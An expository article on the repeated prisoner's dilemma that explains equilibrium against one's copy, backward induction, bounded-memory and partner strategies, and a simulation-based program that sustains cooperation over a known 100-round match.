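# Cooperative Strategies as Nash Equilibria Against Themselves in Repeated Games with Simulation

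## The repeated prisoner's dilemma, equilibrium and simulation

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse when both defect than when both cooperate. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this form in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, which was studying game theory for its possible use in nuclear strategy. Albert Tucker gave the game its name and the story of a prosecutor who separately tempts two suspects to confess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives another example, in which two people each own a cap that the other would prefer, and each must decide whether to hand it over.

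When the same two players meet many times, each can respond to the other's past moves, which makes cooperation easier to sustain. If the players are computer programs, one may also be able to simulate the other before choosing its own move. This raises the question of whether cooperation can be stable even when both players know which round will be the last.

### The payoffs

In the table, the first number in each cell goes to the row player and the second to the column player.

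| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The usual letters for these payoffs are T for the temptation to defect against a cooperator (5), R for the reward of mutual cooperation (3), P for the punishment of mutual defection (1) and S for the sucker's payoff (0). Any numbers with T > R > P > S make a prisoner's dilemma. The values 5, 3, 1 and 0 are the most common in the literature, according to *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024). With these values, defection earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector.

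The players now play 100 rounds and add up their points. If both always cooperate, each gets 300, and if both always defect, each gets 100. A player who always defects against someone who always cooperates gets 500, and the other gets nothing. If they take turns exploiting each other, each gets only 250, since the average of 5 and 0 is below 3. Each player cares about their own total, not the margin over the opponent, so a 300–300 draw is far better than a 104–99 win.

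### Strategies and equilibrium

A strategy for the repeated game fixes a move for the first round and a move for every possible record of earlier rounds. One round has four possible outcomes, so a player in a two-round match faces five situations (the opening, and one for each outcome of round one), which gives 2⁵ = 32 strategies that involve no chance. Before the last round of a 100-round match there are 4⁹⁹ possible records. Nobody can find the best strategy by listing every strategy, and any proof has to cover all possible replies at once.

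Three simple strategies do most of the work in this field:

- **Always-defect** defects in every round, whatever happens. In tournaments it usually goes by the name DefectBot.
- **Tit-for-tat** cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move.
- **Grim trigger** cooperates until anyone defects, and then defects for the rest of the match.

Tit-for-tat and grim trigger do equally well against always-defect. Each cooperates in the first round and defects in the rest, scoring 99 to the opponent's 104. They differ in how they respond to a single defection. Suppose an opponent cooperates for nine rounds and defects in round 10. Tit-for-tat defects once in return, and an opponent that immediately goes back to cooperating finishes with 299 points, one fewer than if it had always cooperated. Grim trigger defects in all 90 remaining rounds, so the opponent can finish with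 at most 122.

A best reply to a strategy is one that gets at least as high a total score against it as any other strategy would. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best replies to each other. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, expressed the idea in terms of "countering". One set of strategies counters another if each player's strategy in the first set gives that player the highest possible payoff against the other players' strategies in the second. A set that counters itself is an equilibrium point.

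The case that matters most for programs is the one in which both players use the same strategy. Write U(a, b) for the total score of strategy a when it plays strategy b. Strategy s is then a Nash equilibrium against itself if

U(s, s) ≥ U(r, s) for every strategy r.

For example, in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, if both players defect, each gets 1, and a player who switches to cooperation gets 0, so defection is an equilibrium against itself. If both cooperate, each gets 3, but a player who switches to defection gets 5, so cooperation is not an equilibrium against itself.

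The inequality allows ties, so a player who switches away from an equilibrium strategy cannot gain but need not lose. For example, a strategy that defects unless the opponent cooperated in round 15 scores the same against always-defect as always-defect scores against itself, because the opponent never cooperates.

### Copies, best replies and tournaments

Discussions of "good" strategies for this game tend to conflate three properties: cooperating with one's copy, being a best reply to one's copy, and winning a tournament. A strategy can have some of these properties without the others.

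A self-cooperating program is one that cooperates in every round when it plays a copy of itself. The simplest example cooperates with everybody. Two copies earn 300 each, but always-defect would earn 500 in place of either, so the program is not a best reply to its copy. Two copies of always-defect earn only 100 each, but they are in equilibrium, because a player who replaced one of them with a more cooperative program would lose a point each time it cooperated. Cooperation with a copy thus neither guarantees equilibrium nor follows from it, and a program with both properties needs some way to ensure that defecting against it lowers the defector's total payoff.

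Success in a tournament depends on who else enters. If none of the other entrants responds to past moves, always-defect is the best entry. If they all cooperate until they meet a defection and then defect for good, unconditional cooperation does better. The political scientist Robert Axelrod invited entries in 1979 for what became the best-known such tournament. Tit-for-tat came first on total points, although it can never outscore its opponent in a match. In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) ranked the same results by matches won instead of points. Tit-for-tat came last with no wins, and the program with the most wins, twelve, had come eleventh on points.

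Whether cooperating with itself helps a program's tournament score depends on the rules. Axelrod's first tournament paired every program with a copy of itself. The standard tournaments that Glynatsi and colleagues describe leave out such pairings, so a program gains nothing directly from how it treats its copy. Whether a program is an equilibrium against itself is a narrower question than how well it does in a tournament. It depends only on whether some other program would score higher against it than its own copy does.

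### What one program can learn about another

The answer may depend on how much a program can find out about its opponent before moving, and there are three levels of access.

At the lowest level, a program sees only the opponent's past moves. Most tournaments work this way. The rules in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, for instance, forbid players to inspect their opponents or identify them by any label, and players are not told the number of rounds. Past moves don't show what an opponent would have done if play had gone differently. Tit-for-tat, grim trigger and unconditional cooperation all cooperate in every round when they meet one another, so they can't be told apart by watching those games, however long they last.

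Simulation means running the opponent's program on a chosen history, which need not have happened, to see what it would do. For example, a program can distinguish tit-for-tat from grim trigger by supplying a history with a single defection in round 10 and cooperation in round 11. In round 12, tit-for-tat cooperates and grim trigger defects. The simulating program never sees the opponent's code. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, class this sort of black-box query as partial transparency and reserve full transparency for cases where each program receives the other's exact program. Simulation is limited because each run yields only one move for one history, and because a program that defects at random once in a million moves will look like a pure cooperator in as many tests as anyone is likely to run.

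A program can do more if it can read its opponent's source code. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, drew on von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Tennenholtz's example program for a single-round dilemma compares its own text with its opponent's, cooperates if they are identical and defects if they are not. Two copies cooperate, and a player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1 instead of 3. The weakness of this scheme is that two programs that behave identically but differ in a line of code will defect against each other. Simulation cannot support such a rule, because it reveals only behaviour. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, consider this an advantage, since two programs that act the same are treated the same.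 Simulation also works on programs too opaque to analyse, such as large neural networks.

### Submitting a program as a commitment

A player who announces "I will cooperate if you will" may gain by ignoring the announcement when the time comes to move, and the other player knows it. Submitting a program removes that later choice, because the designer can't step in at round 100 to take the extra two points. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, describe an upper game in which designers choose programs and a lower game in which the programs choose moves. A program equilibrium, in Tennenholtz's term, is a Nash equilibrium of the upper game. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* compares programs to legal contracts in which each party's commitment depends on the other's, which is probably the closest everyday parallel.

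But commitment alone achieves little. A strategy for the repeated game is already a complete plan, so designers whose programs respond only to past moves face the same equilibrium problem as players who choose strategies directly. The opponent must also be able to examine the commitment before responding to it. If a designer changes a cooperative program so that it defects in round 100, the last round, an opponent restricted to past moves can detect the change only after the match is over. An opponent that can simulate the program could give it a history of 99 cooperative rounds and detect the defection before the first move.

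### Why mutual simulation may never finish

Programs that simulate each other may never finish running. Suppose programs A and B both follow the rule "run my opponent against me, and cooperate if it cooperates". To find B's move, A runs B, which runs A to find A's move, which runs B again, and so on, so no run ever returns an answer. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) raise this infinite regress in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* as the objection to a strategy that otherwise seems natural. The problem is most serious for programs meant to cooperate with themselves. A program that simulates may meet an opponent that does not, but its own copy simulates whenever the program does.

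If the programs produce no moves, there are no payoffs with which to define a best reply. Cooper and colleagues leave the payoffs undefined in such cases and count only programs that halt against the given opponent as possible replies. Tennenholtz avoided the problem by using a programming language without loops, so every program finishes. A contest organiser has to set a time limit and decide what happens to a program that exceeds it.

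Even unlimited computing power would not determine the moves of every pair of programs. If one program is meant to match the other's move and the other is meant to do the opposite, no pair of moves satisfies both rules. If both are meant to match, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy the rules, and nothing in the rules selects one. A workable program needs simulations that end. Designers can ensure this by having each simulation look at a later round than the one before, or by having the program occasionally cooperate without simulating, as in *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018).

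### Known and uncertain length

Suppose both players know that a match will last 100 rounds. The prospect of retaliation can deter defection in round 40 but not in round 100, where a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 instead of 3. If both players expect defection in round 100 whatever happens, cooperating in round 99 brings no later benefit. The same reasoning then applies to round 98, and so on backwards.

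When the length is uncertain, the match continues after each round with probability δ, the continuation probability, and has no known maximum length. The average length is 1/(1 − δ) rounds, or 100 rounds when δ = 0.99, so two players who always cooperate can expect the same 300 points as before. But their incentives are different, because after every round, however late, another will probably follow in which the opponent can respond to a defection.

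Simulation might therefore matter much more when the number of rounds is known. If the number is uncertain, there may always be later rounds in which to retaliate, and it is not obvious that running the opponent adds anything. With a known number, running the opponent on histories that reach the final rounds could reveal a planned defection while there is still time to punish it. A 2014 contest had this format, with matches of exactly 100 rounds and opponents that entrants could run but not read. But the punishing program has the same incentive to defect in the last round as any other program, and it also loses points by punishing. The question is whether some program can cooperate with its copy through all 100 rounds while no other program, including always-defect, would score more against it than its copy does.

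## Proofs without simulation, for known and uncertain length

When both players know that a match has 100 rounds, and their programs respond only to past moves, no program that cooperates with its copy throughout is an equilibrium against itself. If s is such a program, then a program that behaves like s for 99 rounds and then defects scores 99 × 3 + 5 = 302 against s, while a copy of s scores 300. A program that gives up cooperation only in the last few rounds, say the last five, is not an equilibrium against itself either.

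### The last round of cooperation

In a match of known length, every Nash equilibrium has both players defecting in every round actually played. Suppose that Ann's and Bob's strategies are in equilibrium and that somebody cooperates when they meet. Because the match is finite, there is a last round, t, in which anybody cooperates. Suppose Ann cooperates in that round. Now suppose she instead plays as before through round t − 1 and defects from round t onward.

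- Before round t nothing changes, because Bob has seen nothing new.
- In round t Ann gains 2 points if Bob cooperates (5 instead of 3) and 1 point if he defects (1 instead of 0).
- After round t both players were already defecting, so Ann was getting 1 point a round. She still defects, so she gets 1 if Bob defects and 5 if he cooperates, and cannot do worse than before.

Ann's total rises by at least 1 point, so the two strategies were not in equilibrium. If the strategies involve chance, the same argument applies to the last round in which anyone cooperates with positive probability. Abraham Neyman notes in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* that the result also holds for correlated equilibria, in which the players can coordinate through private signals.

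The proof works because defecting is the worst thing Bob can do to a player who defects, and after round t he is already doing it. It would fail in a game with a harsher punishment. Suppose each player had a third move that left both with −10. They could cooperate through round 99 and each threaten to use this move in round 100 if the other had defected. That would be a Nash equilibrium, even though neither would want to carry out the threat. The prisoner's dilemma has no such move, so even empty threats cannot sustain cooperation.

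Simulation would undermine the first step, since Bob could then learn of Ann's change of plan before round t.

### The chain of earlier defections

Two copies of tit-for-tat earn 300 each over 100 rounds. If one designer makes the program defect in round 100, it earns 302 and the other program earns 297. If both designers do this, each program earns 298, and either could then earn more by starting to defect in round 99. In general, if both programs play tit-for-tat but defect in the last k rounds whatever happens, each earns 300 − 2k, and a program that starts defecting one round earlier earns 302 − 2k.

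| Final rounds of defection (k) | Each program's score | Score from defecting one round earlier | Opponent's score in that case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 302 | 297 |
| 1 | 298 | 300 | 295 |
| 2 | 296 | 298 | 293 |
| 50 | 200 | 202 | 197 |
| 99 | 102 | 104 | 99 |
| 100 | 100 | – | – |

Each step gains 2 points for the designer who takes it, but once the other designer follows, both are 2 points worse off than before the step. The chain stops only at always-defect, which is a poor reply to almost every program along the way. Always-defect scores 104 against any of these programs that cooperates in round 1. A copy of the program would score more than that for every k up to 97, the same at k = 98, and less only at k = 99. When the length is known, then, the threat to a cooperative program comes mainly from near-copies that defect slightly earlier.

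Backward induction, which reasons back from round 100, gives a similar result under a stricter standard called subgame-perfect equilibrium. This requires the strategies to be best replies to each other after every possible record of play, including records they would never produce. Defection is better in round 100 after any record, and therefore in every earlier round too, so the only subgame-perfect equilibrium is always-defect against itself.

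Nash equilibrium allows slightly more variety in the strategies, but not in the resulting moves. For example, a program could always defect, except that it cooperates in round 100 if the opponent cooperated in each of the first ten rounds. An opponent who tried to exploit this would lose 10 points to gain 4. The program is therefore an equilibrium against itself, but two copies still defect in all 100 rounds.

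The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that backward induction also makes an odd assumption about beliefs. After 98 rounds of mutual cooperation, each player must still expect the other to defect in round 99, even though the theory predicted defection in all 98 earlier rounds. Some philosophers have concluded that the usual assumptions about rationality undermine themselves here. The proof from the last cooperation avoids this difficulty because it requires only that each strategy be a best reply to the other, whatever the players would believe after a surprise.

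### Near-equilibria

When Flood and Dresher had two people play a prisoner's dilemma 100 times, both players cooperated in 60 of the rounds. Flood thought this counted against Nash's theory. Nash replied that constant defection was the true equilibrium, but that a pair of grim triggers was "very nearly at equilibrium". In *The Social Contract, the Game of Life*, Skyrms (2022) quotes the reply and sees in it the beginnings of several later theories.

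Roy Radner made the idea of near-equilibrium precise in 1986. In an epsilon-equilibrium, each player's average payoff per round is within ε of what the best reply would earn. Over 100 rounds, grim trigger earns 300 points against itself and the best reply earns 302, a difference of 0.02 points per round. Over 1,000 rounds, the difference is 0.002. For any positive ε, grim trigger played against itself is an epsilon-equilibrium if the match is long enough.

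Radner also considered a stricter version, in which strategies must stay within ε of the best reply over the rest of the match, whatever has happened so far. The 2 points from a final defection then matter more as the end approaches. If ε is 0.1, two players can cooperate while at least 20 rounds remain, counting the current one, but must stop once fewer remain. Both versions require players to accept a lower score than they could get. Under the ordinary definition of equilibrium, a program that falls 2 points short of the best reply fails, however long the match.

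### Limited memory

Defecting only in round 100 requires a program to keep track of the round number. In *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985), Neyman showed that cooperation can be an equilibrium if programs are too simple to do this. He modeled a program as a finite automaton, which has a fixed number of states. Each state specifies a move, and the opponent's latest move determines the next state. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger need two states each, and always-defect needs one.

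As long as its opponent keeps cooperating, an automaton receives the same input every round, so once it returns to an earlier state, it must repeat the same cycle of moves. It therefore needs 100 different states to make its first defection in round 100. According to *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), cooperation becomes an equilibrium when both automata have at least two states but fewer states than there are rounds.

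Grim trigger satisfies this condition with the standard payoffs. An automaton with 99 states can wait until round 99 to defect, but grim trigger then defects in round 100. The automaton gets 98 × 3 + 5 + 1 = 300, the same as a copy of grim trigger would get. Tit-for-tat needs a tighter limit because it forgives. An automaton with 50 states can defect in every 50th round and cooperate otherwise. Compared with constant cooperation, it gains 2 points against tit-for-tat in round 50, loses 3 in round 51 and gains 2 in round 100, for a total of 301.

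These limits are far too tight to matter for real programs, since seven bits of memory are enough to count to 100. According to *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, larger automata can also have equilibrium payoffs that approach full cooperation as matches get longer, provided that the size limit on at least one player grows more slowly than exponentially with the number of rounds. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis showed that constant defection is the only equilibrium in a match of n rounds if both automata have at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ states, or about 6 × 10²⁹ states for 100 rounds (described in *Computer Science and Game Theory*). But cooperation in all 100 rounds is impossible in equilibrium once a player has just 100 states, because that player can count to the last round and defect for the extra 2 points.

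A related approach subtracts points for memory instead of limiting it. *Game Theory with Costly Computation* (2008) argues that with any positive penalty, tit-for-tat is an equilibrium against itself in a long enough match. For example, if each extra state carries a fixed penalty, the penalty for counting rounds grows with the length of the match, while the gain from defecting in the last round stays at 2. If the penalty applies to only one player, *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008) describes an equilibrium in which that player uses tit-for-tat and the other defects in the last round. With the standard payoffs, the tit-for-tat player scores 297 and the other scores 302.

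### Doubt about the opponent or the length

Even a small chance that the opponent is not purely self-interested can make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose a player thinks the opponent plays grim trigger with probability p and always defects otherwise. The player could cooperate in round 1, keep cooperating only if the opponent does, and defect in round 100. This strategy gets 302 against grim trigger and 99 against always-defect, while defecting throughout gets 104 and 100. Cooperating at first is therefore better if 198p exceeds 1 − p, so p only has to be just over 0.5%.

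Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues developed the full argument in *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1982), where the doubt can concern a player's options, motives or behaviour. A self-interested opponent can also gain from this doubt by cooperating early on, which keeps the other player uncertain and lets both benefit from cooperation for a while. Skyrms explains that it may even be enough for one player to know that the other is rational but hope to seem irrational itself. Cooperation still breaks down near the end of the game.

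This theory explains how people might cooperate, but it addresses a different question because it depends on players being uncertain about their opponents. In a test for equilibrium against oneself, the opponent is fixed as a copy, so there is nothing to be uncertain about. A program that could run its opponent could also remove much of the uncertainty.

The uncertainty can concern the length of the match instead. Backward induction needs the number of rounds T to be common knowledge, meaning that both players know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. In *Cooperation in repeated games* (1999), Neyman proved that a tiny departure from common knowledge is enough for cooperation. His theorem allows all of the following to hold at once:

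- Both players are certain of T to within a fixed number of rounds, K.
- With probability 1 − ε they know T exactly, and this knowledge is mutual to order εT (they know that they know it, and so on for that many levels).
- The deviation of T from its expected value is exponentially small.

An earlier version, *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, has the players certain of the length to within a single round.

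A simpler example comes from *Finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments without a commonly known end* (2012). One player receives the true number of rounds and the other receives a number five lower, and neither knows which they have. If the match lasts 100 rounds, the player told 95 learns the true length when round 96 begins. The player told 100 cannot rule out 105 until the match stops. Both constant defection and cooperation until the second-last round are then subgame-perfect outcomes. Salmi (2024), in *Private Information about the Game Horizon*, obtains cooperation when players have private deadlines, even if their information is arbitrarily close to common knowledge.

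The known-length result is therefore fragile in theory. But when an organiser publishes a rule of exactly 100 rounds, the length is common knowledge, or close to it, and the programs have no private information about it.

### Thresholds when the length is uncertain

When the length is uncertain and has no maximum, the players reach round 2 with probability δ (the continuation probability) and round 3 with probability δ², so a steady payoff of x per round has an expected total of x/(1 − δ). Two grim triggers each expect R/(1 − δ). A player who defects in the first round gets T, and then at most P in each later round. Cooperation is at least as good if

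R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 2/4 = 1/2.

At δ = 1/2, cooperation and defection both have an expected total of 6. At δ = 0.99, the expected totals are 300 for cooperation and 104 for defection. Waiting to defect does not help, because the expected number of remaining rounds is the same after every round.

No other self-cooperating program can be a Nash equilibrium against itself at a lower continuation probability than grim trigger needs. An opponent who defects in every round gets 5 in the first round and at least 1 in each later round, however the program reacts. Grim trigger gives that opponent exactly 1 in each later round.

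Tit-for-tat has a further weakness, because a player can defect, accept one round of punishment and defect again. Its next move depends only on the opponent's last one, so there are just three replies to compare: cooperating throughout, defecting throughout, and alternating between defection and cooperation. Alternation has an expected total of (T + δS)/(1 − δ²). This is no better than cooperating if

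δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S) = 2/3.

Tit-for-tat must meet both thresholds, so with the standard payoffs it needs δ of at least 2/3. At δ = 0.6, two copies of tit-for-tat earn an expected 7.5 points each. Always-defect earns an expected 6.5 against tit-for-tat, but alternation earns about 7.8. So a program can withstand always-defect without being an equilibrium against itself.

Tit-for-tat's retaliation can also hurt the program that carries it out. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects once by mistake and the other retaliates, they take turns defecting from then on. If the other forgives the defection, they return to mutual cooperation, which gives a higher payoff when δ is above 2/3. Tit-for-tat is therefore not subgame perfect, although grim trigger is subgame perfect when δ is at least 1/2. This matters less for submitted programs, since nobody can step in to cancel the retaliation.

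Always-defect remains an equilibrium against itself at every value of δ, because cooperating with it loses a point however long the match lasts. At δ = 0.99, two copies of always-defect have an expected score only a third of that of two grim triggers. Uncertain length therefore adds cooperative equilibria without removing the uncooperative one. There are also many equilibria in between, because players who are patient enough can sustain any frequency of mutual cooperation, from none to all, in some equilibrium (a result known as the folk theorem). Which equilibrium a population reaches depends partly on how many cooperators it starts with.

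### A random length with a known maximum

The first defection against grim trigger gains T − R = 2 points immediately and loses R − P = 2 points in each later round. So whatever the rule for ending the match, grim trigger is an equilibrium against itself exactly when the expected number of later rounds is at least 1 at every round the match can reach. An uncertain length does not guarantee this. With a constant δ, the expected number is δ/(1 − δ), so the threshold is again 1/2.

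A known maximum always violates this condition, because no rounds follow the last possible one. Suppose matches continue with probability 0.99 but always stop at round 1,000. A player who reaches round 1,000 gains by defecting. There is again a last round in which anybody would cooperate, so the proof from the last cooperation applies and every Nash equilibrium has constant defection.

The incentive that causes all this is tiny. A match has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of reaching round 1,000, so planning to defect in that round adds less than 0.0001 points to the expected total. Grim trigger is therefore very close to an equilibrium by Radner's standard, but it is not an exact equilibrium, and neither is any other cooperative program.

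The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the argument about known maximums to Kavka and Carroll. In its example, a shopkeeper and a customer cannot make more than 10¹² transactions, so it seems that they should never cooperate. Becker and Cudd observed that the argument doesn't need a maximum if the chance of continuing eventually becomes small enough and stays small. With the standard payoffs, self-cooperation fails if the match can reach a round after which fewer than one more round is expected. The encyclopedia's reply is that both arguments assume too much about a shopkeeper, who would have to work out the day on which defection becomes the better choice and believe that the customer had done the same. A programmer who has read the contest rules may be able to do that.

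### Partner strategies

Grim trigger and tit-for-tat belong to a larger family of strategies that Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund (2015), in *Partners or rivals?*, call partners. A partner is never the first to defect, and whenever it averages less than R per round, its opponent does too. A partner is a best reply to itself, since an opponent can get R only by letting the partner get R as well. "Mild" partners are also never the first to defect, but they need only ensure that no opponent averages more than R. Among strategies that are never the first to defect, the mild partners are exactly those that are equilibria against themselves.

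A program that sees only past moves is self-cooperating exactly when it never defects first, because it cannot distinguish a copy of itself from any other opponent that has cooperated in every round so far. A self-cooperating program of this kind must therefore cooperate with an unconditional cooperator, even though it could exploit one.

Akin (2012), in *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found all the equilibria of this sort among memory-one strategies, which depend only on the previous round. He considered infinitely long matches and judged strategies by their long-run average payoff. A memory-one strategy has four probabilities of cooperating, p_CC, p_CD, p_DC and p_DD, where the first letter is its own previous move and the second is the opponent's. It must have p_CC = 1 to keep cooperating with a copy of itself.

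The proof relies on the fact that, over a long match, a player stops cooperating as often as it starts again. If v_CD is the share of rounds in which the player cooperates and the opponent defects, and v_DC and v_DD are defined similarly, then

(1 − p_CD)v_CD = p_DC·v_DC + p_DD·v_DD.

This holds whatever the opponent does. With the standard payoffs, the opponent's average exceeds 3 by 2v_CD − 3v_DC − 2v_DD. Combining the two expressions shows that no opponent can average more than 3 if

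2p_DC ≤ 3(1 − p_CD) and p_DD ≤ 1 − p_CD,

provided that p_CD is below 1. If either inequality fails, some opponent can do better than 3. The opponent to use is either always-defect or a strategy that cooperates except after mutual cooperation.

Some forgiveness is compatible with these conditions. A version of tit-for-tat that overlooks each defection with probability q is an equilibrium against itself if q is at most 1/3. Above that, an opponent gains by alternating between defection and cooperation. Win-stay lose-shift, which cooperates when both players made the same move in the previous round and defects otherwise, is also an equilibrium against itself, but only barely. Always-defect gets 5 and 1 in turn against it, an average of 3, which is the same as it would get by cooperating. An opponent can therefore reduce win-stay lose-shift's average to 0.5 without lowering its own.

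Hilbe and colleagues extended the conditions to matches that continue with probability δ. With the standard payoffs, the inequalities become

2p_DC ≤ 3(1 − p_CD) − 2(1 − δ)/δ and p_DD ≤ 1 − p_CD − (1 − δ)/δ.

The new terms reflect the chance that the match will end before the player can retaliate. They rule out win-stay lose-shift at every δ below 1. At δ = 0.99, always-defect scores about 301 points on average against it, while a copy of it scores 300. The inequalities are easiest to satisfy when p_CD, p_DC and p_DD are all zero, as in grim trigger, so if grim trigger is not a partner at a given δ, no memory-one strategy is.

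A partner sometimes gets less than its opponent. Hilbe and colleagues call a strategy competitive if, like always-defect, it never does. When δ is below 1, a competitive strategy can never be the first to cooperate, because always-defect would get ahead of it and stay ahead. A partner has to cooperate in the first round, so no strategy can be both a partner and competitive.

Glynatsi, Nowak and Hilbe (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, studied strategies that respond to the opponent's last n moves, again in matches without end. They worked mainly with the donation game, a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player b. For strategies that simply count recent defections, the condition is that after k defections in the last n rounds, the probability of cooperating is at most

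1 − (k/n)(c/b).

If b is three times c and n is 2, a partner can cooperate with probability up to 5/6 after one defection and 2/3 after two. Tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, is too lenient because an opponent who defects every other round never triggers its punishment.

Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2026), in *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games*, cover uncooperative equilibria as well, for strategies that respond only to the opponent's last move. In the donation game, let p_C and p_D be the probabilities of cooperating after the opponent cooperates and defects. Their theorem then gives three kinds of strategy that are equilibria against themselves:

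- Strategies that always cooperate with a copy have p_C = 1 and p_D ≤ 1 − c/b.
- Strategies that always defect against a copy have p_D = 0 and p_C ≤ c/b.
- Strategies that use both moves against a copy have p_C − p_D = c/b, which gives every opponent the same average payoff.

Tit-for-tat is cooperative if it cooperates in the first round. Always-defect is uncooperative, as are strategies that return cooperation, but too rarely to make it worth offering.

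## A program that checks later rounds and cooperates with its copy

If programs can simulate their opponents, one of them can cooperate with its copy in all 100 rounds of a match of known length and still be a best reply to that copy. After the 2014 contest, one of the entrants posted an example with three rules:

1. If either player has ever defected, defect.
2. Otherwise, in round 98, run the opponent in round 99 on a history of 98 cooperative rounds, and in round 100 on a history of 99 cooperative rounds. If it defects in either run, or a run takes too long, defect.
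3. Otherwise, cooperate.

The first rule is grim trigger, which punishes past defections. This is enough to deter defection in most of the match, but not in the last round, when no time remains to retaliate. The second rule therefore retaliates in advance against defections the program finds by simulating later rounds. A program that follows both rules is a look-ahead program.

### Two copies

Suppose Ann and Bob both submit this program. Neither copy defects in the first 97 rounds. In round 98, Ann's copy simulates what Bob's copy would do in round 99. The history contains no defection and the simulated round is not 98, so Bob's copy cooperates under the third rule without simulating anything. The same happens when Ann's copy simulates round 100. Ann's copy therefore cooperates in round 98, as does Bob's, and they go on to score 300 each.

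Any two programs that simulate only later rounds always finish, no matter how often they simulate each other, because each simulation concerns a later round than the one before and there are only 100 rounds. The rule "run my opponent and cooperate if it cooperates" never finishes against its copy because each run starts another run of the same round. Cooper and colleagues use a similar method for single-round games, but their programs run each other at earlier steps of an imaginary repeated game and stop at the first step.

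An answer may still take too long to be useful. If a program runs its opponent in the next round only, its first move against a copy takes a chain of 99 runs. If it runs its opponent in every later round, and each of those runs does the same, the first move takes 2⁹⁹ − 1 runs, or about 6 × 10²⁹, compared with two for the posted program.

### Why no reply scores more than 300

Consider first an opponent that involves no chance. If it first defects in round k, and the look-ahead program cooperates up to and including that round, the opponent gets 3 points in each of the k − 1 earlier rounds, 5 in round k and at most 1 in each of the 100 − k rounds that remain. Its total is at most

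3(k − 1) + 5 + (100 − k) = 2k + 102.

This total rises with k, but a defection in round 98 still brings only 298. The remaining case is an opponent that cooperates through round 98 but would defect afterwards. The look-ahead program's check detects this, so the program defects in round 98. The opponent then gets 0 in that round and at most 1 in each of the last two.

| What the opponent does | Its highest possible score |
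|---|---|
| Cooperates in every round | 300 |
| First defects in round 1 | 104 |
| First defects in round 50 | 202 |
| First defects in round 97 | 296 |
| First defects in round 98, with cooperation in both runs | 298 |
| First defects in round 98, with a defection in either run | 294 |
| Cooperates through round 98, with a defection in either run | 293 |

The look-ahead program responds the same way whether an opponent defects in a run or takes too long, so the opponent does no better by taking too long than by defecting.

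Chance makes the check less reliable. Suppose the opponent cooperates through round 99 and then defects in round 100 with probability p, drawing a fresh random number each time it runs. The check misses the defection with probability 1 − p. In that case the opponent expects 3 + 3 + (3 + 2p) = 9 + 2p points from the last three rounds. With probability p, the check finds a defection, and the opponent gets 0 in round 98. Its best response is to defect in the last two rounds, for a total of 2. Its expected score over the three rounds is therefore

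(1 − p)(9 + 2p) + 2p = 9 − 5p − 2p².

This is below 9 for every positive p. Even an opponent that defects once in a million matches, which the check will almost never detect, loses slightly on average. A smaller p makes both detection and the extra 2 points rarer, and detection lowers the opponent's score by about 7 points. Adding a chance of defection in round 99 lowers the expected score further. Defecting in round 98 or earlier always leaves the opponent worse off than cooperating to the end, so doing it at random cannot help.

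The look-ahead program is thus a Nash equilibrium against itself. Other programs can also score 300 against it, but only by cooperating in all 100 rounds, as tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation do, and then the look-ahead program gets 300 too. Any opponent that reduces the look-ahead program's score below 300 also scores below 300 itself, so the look-ahead program is a partner in the sense of Hilbe and colleagues. No program restricted to past moves can be a partner in this match.

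### The step that fails in the earlier proof

*Optimin achieves super-Nash performance* (2022) deals with tit-for-tat's weakness in the last round by replacing equilibrium with a different criterion, which tit-for-tat generally satisfies. The look-ahead program satisfies the equilibrium criterion itself, because defecting in the last round no longer benefits a player.

In the proof from the last cooperation, Ann plays as before until the last round in which anyone cooperates, and defects from then on. The proof assumes that this changes nothing in earlier rounds, because Bob has seen nothing new. That assumption fails if Bob uses the look-ahead program. Suppose Ann changes her program to defect in round 100. In round 98, Bob's program finds the change, and Ann's score falls from 300 to 293 instead of rising to 302 as she expected.

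The other steps still hold. Once Ann reaches round 100 with a cooperating opponent, defecting earns her 2 extra points, and Bob has no punishment worse than defection. Simulation only lets him use that punishment earlier, against an opponent who has cooperated in every round so far.

The table below compares the look-ahead program with always-defect, grim trigger, and a version of grim trigger that also defects in round 100. Each entry is the row program's score against the column program.

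| | Look-ahead | Grim trigger | Grim trigger with final defection | Always-defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Look-ahead** | 300 | 300 | 298 | 99 |
| **Grim trigger** | 300 | 300 | 297 | 99 |
| **Grim trigger with final defection** | 293 | 302 | 298 | 99 |
| **Always-defect** | 104 | 104 | 104 | 100 |

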